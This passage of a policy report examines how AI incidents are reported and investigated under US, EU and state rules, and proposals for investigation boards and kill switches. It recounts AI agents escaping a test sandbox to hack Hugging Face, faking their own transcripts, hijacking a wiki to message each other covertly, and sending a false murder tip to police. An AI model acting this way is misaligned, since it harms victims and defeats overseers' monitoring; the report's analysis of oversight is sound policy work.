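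Developers have their own reason to hesitate. Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic's experience won't have reassured other companies. It searched for old incidents and reported them to the task force, which accused it that same day of fraudulent use of government systems. Anthropic is not known to have suffered any worse consequence.

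The administration could apply both policies to developers without contradicting itself. The threats to companies in the October statement concerned delay, poor repairs and refusal to take responsibility. A developer that reports an incident within, say, three days and fixes the problem has done none of these things, so the government could promise not to use the report against it while still punishing developers that hide incidents. To be useful, the promise would have to bind every agency that reads the report. The FTC, which was already investigating AI companies, helps lead the task force, so a developer that reports to the task force may also be reporting to its regulator. Congress would have to pass a law to protect reports from private lawsuits and state prosecutors.

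### The dates agreed under the White House accord

The administration has got more specific commitments from companies through a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on it. On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle some dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

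By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

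An auditor already inside the company when an agent escapes could start work sooner than METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face breach. But the company will choose and pay the auditor, and the White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't say whether the auditor may take findings to the government or publish them. None of the listed dates concerns incident reporting.

### A civilian testing centre without a permanent head

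CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the civilian body best placed to understand these reports, but it is poorly equipped for the work. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. The centre released an assessment of a Chinese model in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

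Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The news site The Information, citing a White House official, reported that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

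Critics told AP that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said the choice of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

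The administration's reply is mostly about efficiency. The official who spoke to The Information said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making. Others told AP that the move could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. Kratsios does seem to want that. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A House bill would double the budget to $20 million, and its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions but pointed to the task force and the report it had commissioned from the science advisers.

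These are good reasons for moving a group of policy advisers, but weaker ones for moving a body that may have to find out why a model failed. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If Fable 5 later caused a serious accident, CAISSI's staff, who would report to the White House, would have to ask whether the government's analysis had missed something.

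### Should an intelligence chief be in charge?

Clayton can quickly find out whether a foreign state was involved, which nobody at a civilian agency can do. In a case like the hypothetical port incident, he could ask the agencies that watch the suspected foreign service, and PPD-41 already gives his office the role of supplying such intelligence. The first case didn't need this help because Anthropic's own transcripts showed what had sent the visa forms and the false tip.

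The task force is also fast. It answered Anthropic within a day, whereas news of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. A single, well-known place to report would have prevented much of that delay. A body close to the president can also get several departments to act on a report at once. Anthropic's cases involved federal, state and local agencies, and somebody had to make sure they all checked their websites. A civilian official with the same access to the president could do this too, but Trump gave that access to Clayton.

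The objection about secrecy is partly speculative, because the reporting system isn't finished. Clayton has promised "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and the government, but the public has no obvious part in it. An intelligence office routinely classifies information, and other developers may well be unable to read reports that arrive through a defence official. Michael could avoid much of this by having companies split each report into an unclassified account of what the agent did and a separate annex for anything about foreign states.

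Clayton's duty to promote the industry is a more basic problem. Trump told him to make sure that the United States continues to lead the world in AI, and Clayton has said he wants the government informed without "holding people back". This duty conflicts with his job as an investigator, because finding that a leading model is unsafe to deploy would make it harder for him to keep America first. Congress made the NTSB independent of the transportation department to avoid a similar conflict.

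The task force would be least convincing after an incident involving the government's own AI. If a Pentagon AI agent damaged a hospital's network, the report would go through a system designed by a Pentagon official to a task force he helps lead. Ferguson's presence helps somewhat with incidents at private companies, because the FTC can investigate a company without calling it an enemy. But the FTC has no authority over the Pentagon, so he couldn't investigate the hospital incident.

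## Reporting to civilian regulators in the European Union and the United States

The Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports in October without naming a penalty for withholding them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had to send such reports to a civilian regulator since August 2025, and the regulator has been able to fine them since August 2026. California has imposed a narrower duty since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under rules that lawyers say may not cover it. California officials say the company had no duty to tell the state, even though it is based there.

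### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this category. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of these models must address. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

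Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near-miss doesn't count because at least one of these outcomes must have occurred.

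The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

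The Code treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although they are not among the Act's four outcomes. The Commission's guidelines also treat them as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. The reporting deadlines do not address slow detection, and neither does the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure.

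The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests for information. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

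The power to evaluate models is the regulators' most useful power for finding the causes of an incident. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. OpenAI wouldn't let METR and Redwood question the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office could demand access to that model if the Act covers it, even though OpenAI never released it.

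### The military and national security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. The legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who is harmed. If a defence ministry's supply agent, built on a commercial model, strayed into a civilian railway's network and disabled its ticketing, the ministry would not have to report the incident to the AI Office. The railway might have to report the failure under the EU's cyber security rules, but it wouldn't have the agent's logs. American aviation law takes roughly the opposite approach, since the NTSB leads the investigation when a military aircraft collides with a civilian one.

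It is less clear whether the developer must report. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems, but Article 55 applies to models, so a company that sells the same model to the public might still have to report its part in the accident. However, the company may never hear about the accident if the ministry runs the model on a classified network.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the ministry also used the agent for civilian disaster relief, the Act would apply to that use. But an EU intelligence service that tested models for national security purposes could probably claim the exclusion after an accident like AISI's, and the public would then depend on the service to investigate itself.

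### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

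Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
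4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

The first is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most advanced model, the theft would meet the definition only if someone was hurt.

A company has to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, OES must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year. This may show that incidents are increasing, but it probably won't help an engineer prevent one.

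New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois also requires outside audits, which could uncover incidents that a company missed or wrongly decided not to report. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York and Illinois will therefore get much the same few reports as California, but sooner.

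### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, entered Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody was killed or injured, and no critical infrastructure failed. That leaves mainly "serious harm to property" under the AI Act's definition, a phrase that is hard to apply to copied code. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers the attack much more clearly because it was a serious cybersecurity breach.

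A second dispute is over when the Act starts to apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, relies on this exemption and argues that the reporting duty also relates to market access. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view. The official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

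The official's reading makes practical sense, but the text offers little support for it, because it has no exception for escapes. Article 2(8) does leave tests in real-world conditions out of its research exemption, but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside a laboratory.

The Commission has two better arguments. First, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, so an exemption for models not yet on the market doesn't obviously cover them. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*. People familiar with the Commission's plans said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case about poor precautions would avoid the question of whether OpenAI had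 to file a report.

In California, the first three categories fail for lack of injuries or damage on the scale the law requires. The fourth has several conditions, and a company only has to report if the incident meets all of them:

| Words in the definition | Reasons they might apply | Reasons they might not |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Agents faked records in at least 96 transcripts | The fakes that reviewers found were small tests and easy to spot |
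| "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" (which the law excludes) | The test measured hacking ability, not deception | OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see how far the models would go |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company together | Nobody was hurt and the known damage was limited |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site doesn't report which words he relied on. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to satisfy, and it probably decides the case. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published evidence of faked transcripts. That evidence makes it easier to show that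 the first condition was met, but does little to show that the last one was.

California's law excludes a test only if it was designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in its simpler explanation, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Under that broader reading, developers in future cases could avoid reporting anything a model did during a test.

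Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom hadn't vetoed it in 2024. He may be right, since SB 1047 counted either a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of a developer's controls as grounds for a report. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which meant mass casualties or comparable damage, and OpenAI's lawyers could have contested the word "demonstrably" too.

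A company must know how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information. Data protection law handles this problem better because its reporting duty depends on what happened to the data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a breach of personal data counts under British and EU law even when no human carried out an attack. But the duty falls mainly on the organisation holding the data, so it wouldn't make OpenAI explain its agents' behaviour.

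### What Brussels did with OpenAI's notice

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident by 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so it would have met the Code's five-day deadline if its private briefing to the Commission counted as a report.

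The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August. In one group of requests it asked developers about model security, outside testing and monitoring, and in another it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but by 9 October OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among them, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

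These were mostly general questions about precautions. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced this in Lisbon three days later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

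Another OpenAI incident shows how much the reporting system depends on the company. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German wiki and filled it with about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission later acknowledged receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

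In the other case, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act is vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law.

The Commission received the companies' latest replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", although some newspapers had called the October inquiries an investigation. The Commission doesn't appear to have published OpenAI's notice, its own questions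 or the replies, and it hasn't announced a breach of the Act or a penalty.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies under consumer protection law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

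Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Under section 6(b), it can also order companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025 to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

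A section 6(b) study is the closest thing the FTC has to a safety investigation, because it can examine a whole industry and end in a public report. The FTC could ask every large developer how often its agents had left a test environment, how long staff took to notice, and what they told the victims. The answers would help show how many companies have had similar incidents and said nothing, a question KQED raised in July.

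Enforcement is harder because the FTC must prove that a practice was deceptive or unfair. Deception requires a misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers. The FTC might have a case against a company that advertised secure testing while ignoring alerts, but a company that promised nothing would be harder to pursue. An unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the injury must outweigh the benefits.

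Many AI incidents don't fit either test well. Hugging Face was harmed as the owner of a computer system, while the Medicare portal belonged to a foreign government. Claude's false murder tip went to a police department, which wasn't buying a product or service. The FTC could still call careless testing unfair if it endangered customers' data at the company the agents attacked. But the FTC would be investigating the risk to those customers, and might have no legal reason to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

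The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It often settles the case with an order that requires new practices, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Such orders are a reasonable way to improve a company's security over several years, but learning from an accident this way is slow.

State attorneys general can use similar laws. According to Mission Local, California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack even though the company had no duty to report it. A prosecutor can therefore ask about an incident that falls below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

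### Do regulators make good investigators?

A regulator can demand the evidence that OpenAI kept out of METR's review, such as evidence about what on-call staff knew on 27 June and whether training had encouraged the agents' behaviour. OpenAI can't end the regulator's inquiry by withdrawing an invitation or remove findings it dislikes from the regulator's file, although it can ask the regulator to keep trade secrets confidential.

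Regulators who ask for a candid account can also use it to impose a fine, which makes witnesses guarded, much as a criminal inquiry does. The penalty for incomplete answers makes this worse, because an early report is nearly always incomplete. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by letting companies send a first report and add to it later.

It is unclear whether fines have made companies less candid, because there are only two or three cases to judge from. OpenAI briefed Brussels in July, before the Commission could fine it, and filed no formal report on RubyGems afterwards. That looks like what a critic of fines would predict, but the RubyGems incident may have fallen below the threshold, and OpenAI did file a report on the wiki.

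When a company is guarded, regulators can hear from its staff instead. The AI Office runs a secure inbox through which engineers and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). These channels depend on an employee knowing that something went wrong, so they wouldn't have revealed the false police tip during the 72 days when nobody at Anthropic had noticed it.

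*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, identifies a larger gap. It observes that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies themselves. The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation after a serious incident, or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The AI Office can receive an excellent explanation of why a model attacked another company and keep it in a confidential file while a competing developer makes the same mistake.

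Formal proceedings might lead to a public decision, but it would mainly be about which legal duty OpenAI or Anthropic had broken. The maintenance on TWA 800 met accepted practice, and an AI developer could likewise follow every rule and still discover a dangerous fault that other companies need to know about.

The AI Office isn't independent of politics either. It belongs to the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade relations with Washington, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Bloomberg warns that the planned proceedings could increase tensions with Washington. The Commission could reduce suspicion of political motives by asking its scientific panel of outside experts, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to examine the models and publish what it safely can, though the Act doesn't require this.

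## Proposals for an AI investigation board and for security-led response

The European Commission can make a company explain an AI incident but doesn't have to disclose what it learns. The United States has no federal body that is required to ask for an explanation. Members of Congress, researchers and companies have proposed several remedies, most of them since the Hugging Face breach. Some want a civilian board to find the causes of incidents and publish them. Others worry more about the first few hours of an emergency and would let the government order a company to switch its system off.

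### Senator Markey's investigation board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely investigate and report their own agents' break-ins, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Under the bill, the president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the NTSB.

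The board could subpoena evidence but would have no regulatory role. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. Under the bill, it would also have to examine breakdowns in regulation, coordination and incident response, so it could criticise the government as well as companies. Organisations and individuals could send it anonymised reports of near-misses.

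Senators had already heard arguments about subpoena power at a January 2024 hearing on the old Cyber Safety Review Board. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told them that the power would be useful where companies have profits to protect, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Wheeler (2024) testified that the board should have that power but rarely use it. She also wanted more than five staff, including technical people who could work alongside an organisation after an attack. An AI board would need many more staff, since METR and Redwood's three reviewers had to have a model do most of their reading.

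Appointments are probably the weak point of Markey's design, because a president who didn't want an investigation could decline to nominate anyone. Fixed terms would help, especially if members could stay on until their successors took office.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a rival bill sponsored by Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, appeared in the House on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would have no enforcement powers, and its reviews wouldn't assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, as ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains. These rules, and others on conflicts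 of interest, address Representative Garbarino's main complaints about the old board.

Luttrell's board would have a harder time criticising the administration, because CISA's leaders answer to the president. But his bill has sponsors from both parties. Neither bill appears to have reached a committee vote by early December. If both lapse in January, the Democrats' new House majority may help a new version of either one advance.

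### Two incidents the board might investigate

Markey's board would investigate major cyber incidents on federal civilian systems and on non-federal systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, even though Hugging Face is a private company, because hundreds of agents took part in the attack and many other developers store their models and data there.

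OpenAI could argue that the incident wasn't major, since the agents downloaded only four private repositories. It could also argue that Hugging Face, unlike a power grid, isn't critical infrastructure. This second argument would be stronger under SC Media's narrower description of the bill, as covering hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. But the government already treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, and Hugging Face could reasonably claim to belong to it.

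If the board took the case, it could subpoena the evidence that OpenAI kept out of METR's review. OpenAI could still claim legal privilege over some documents and might go to court over others.

In the second case, an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The site is a federal civilian system, so the case meets the first part of the test. It probably fails the rest, because the department never processed the incomplete forms and the event is hard to call a major cyber incident. It doesn't look much like a near-miss either, because the bill's reporting system is for events that could have disrupted critical communications or commerce or exposed sensitive information.

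The board could therefore investigate the attack on a private company but probably not the misuse of a government website. That may be the right result for 20 incomplete forms, but the same rule would also exclude an agent that filed 20,000 complete ones and delayed real applicants for months without hacking anything. A board that uses cyber security criteria to decide when to investigate will miss some of the control incidents that matter most to the public.

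The limit to federal *civilian* systems also appears to exclude incidents in which an agent damages only a military network. But if a Pentagon agent strayed into a hospital's computers, the board would have a claim to the case because those computers are non-federal systems that support critical infrastructure, although the Pentagon might resist handing over the logs.

### A federal investigator, better reports and a confidential exchange

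Arnold and Llerena, who showed how little the state laws require companies to report, want a federal investigator too. Their proposal, made in the Guardian in September and covered in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), would let the investigator compel evidence, set clear triggers for opening a case and give one agency priority when several want the same evidence. The priority rule is as important as subpoena power, because without it a board with full legal powers can still spend its first month arguing with the FBI about who may copy a server.

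Arnold, who supports civilian investigation, has also said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". In remarks published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Arnold asks for mandatory reporting, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and a government emergency response capability that is in place before the next major incident.

GovAI concentrates on what companies should have to do, whoever investigates them. Its seven recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell who an agent belongs to, and produce plans to fix failures, with follow-up checks that the fixes were made. GovAI also wants governments to try safe harbours, meaning promises of leniency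 for companies that report early and candidly.

This approach would catch more incidents than Markey's bill because the developer's duty would apply regardless of who owns the computer the agent reached. It would cover both the visa forms and the Australian Medicare portal. The main uncertainty is who would do the independent investigations. If developers could choose and pay the investigators, they might prefer those who ask fewer questions.

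Representative Ro Khanna has called for a stronger agency, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Such an agency would already know a model well when something went wrong. But it would also have approved the model, which would give it a reason to blame the operator.

Industry has proposed running its own exchange for AI incident findings. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. Members would report incidents and near-misses in confidence, analyse them together without assigning blame, and publish tests and advice for others to use. Under the draft, governance would be neutral so that no single company controls the findings.

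Under SAFE, a company would have to tell an affected organisation immediately and file a confidential report within four business days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would also have to warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours and, subject to security limits, publish preliminary findings within 30 days. It would then have to provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The draft also handles intent better than the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft as saying, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain it. Nobody would have to decide right away whether an attacker had instructed the agent.

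The model for SAFE is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots report their own mistakes. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who has used the system says it works because reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone; NASA protects the pilot's identity; and prompt reporting brings limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

SAFE can't offer the immunity. Its draft states that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, and TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the records a company saved to help everyone learn. TinyFish is right that companies will hesitate. But a private exchange shouldn't cancel a victim's right to sue, and only legislators could decide how much of that right to give up for better information. Until they do, SAFE will probably work best for near-misses, because they leave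 no victim who could sue.

### The case for emergency powers

A board that takes a year to publish a report, however good, is little help while an AI agent is still moving through a network. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to urgent national security threats from AI, including a loss of control. It borrows from counter-terrorism, cyber security and pandemic planning because officials in those fields also prepare for events without knowing what form they will take or when they will happen.

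Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written much about preventing loss of control but very little about how to respond to it. His framework begins with containing the system and neutralising the threat, then covers infrastructure and institutions that would make a catastrophe less likely. It deals with systems outside anyone's control, a much worse situation than a typical control incident such as AISI's, in which staff could still shut down every run within an hour of their alert.

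A review board couldn't do the urgent work during an AI incident. NTSB investigators reach crash sites quickly, but only after the crash. A board also can't establish by itself whether a foreign intelligence service secretly directed an AI agent, because the best evidence might come from an intercepted message or an informant. Intelligence agencies can look for that evidence immediately and use it to warn likely targets without revealing its source.

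Preparation matters more than the choice of agency if officials would otherwise improvise. RAND, a research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the National Security Council's most senior officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Somani and colleagues, also writing for RAND, see a role for the emergency services but also urge governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and design systems securely from the start.

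Deciding in advance what counts as an emergency would also make it harder for an official to declare one because it is convenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a warning scale that runs up to level 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents with AI in ordinary use, or several consistent research findings. At level 5, controls have broken down and corrective measures don't work.

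The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale. It caused measurable harm and some agents faked their records, which are both signs of level 4. But it came from one company's test, and the scale mostly counts incidents in ordinary use. Officials could reasonably give it ratings two levels apart, so a government shouldn't let the rating alone trigger emergency powers.

China has gone further in treating AI incidents as emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters. A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

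In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would create the most direct emergency power. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order leading companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. DHS would first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

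As written, the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. In that incident, OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the kill switch is to be used in response. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year.

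Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities or incidents, including attempts by a model to resist shutdown. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Commerce could share reports with intelligence agencies and police, and would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the gravest cases. Unlike California's law, the bill would cover the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.

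The other bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, addresses rogue agents but grants no emergency powers. It would have NIST write standards within a year for checking what agents do, keeping an inventory of them and producing tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). CISA would help civilian agencies apply the standards. The logs could be the bill's most useful part for investigators, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

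The more detailed proposals differ mainly in what they would make a company do:

| Proposal | Trigger | Compulsion | Who runs it | Publication | Protection for reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Major cyber incidents on federal civilian or non-federal systems | Subpoenas | Five Senate-confirmed members | Public reports | Anonymised near-miss reports |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incidents, after a majority vote | No enforcement power | Board inside CISA | Public selection criteria, with protection for sensitive material | Reviews assign no liability |
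| GovAI | Incidents and near-misses, including in tests | Mandatory reports and investigations | Independent investigators | Lessons shared across the industry | Trial safe harbours |
| SAFE | Incidents and near-misses, whatever the intent | None, but members accept deadlines | Neutral industry body | Preliminary findings in 30 days | Confidentiality without immunity |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing | Reports, shutdown orders, daily fines | DHS | Reports go to DHS | None known |
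| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches, safety incidents | Reports within seven days | Commerce Department | Congressional leaders told of the gravest cases | Safeguards for sensitive information |

### When nobody knows whether a foreign state is involved

Most of these proposals could coexist, since one agency can stop an AI agent and another can study it. They conflict when nobody knows what kind of incident has occurred. According to ElcomSoft, a forensic software company, Hugging Face didn't know which model had broken in or who was running it when it announced its breach, and the public had to wait five days for OpenAI to provide the answer. A government could accuse the wrong country during a delay of that length.

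The imaginary port is a good test because some of the agent's traffic passed through a server that a hostile intelligence service had used before. Suppose analysts need a week to find out whether that service directed the agent.

With a power like Lieu's, DHS could have the agent switched off on the first morning, without first finding out who was behind it. A mistaken order would do little harm if it stopped a freight scheduler, but much more if it stopped a widely used model, such as the two that Anthropic had to switch off in June. A shutdown also wouldn't show why the incident happened, and the port's operators would still want to know whether it could happen again.

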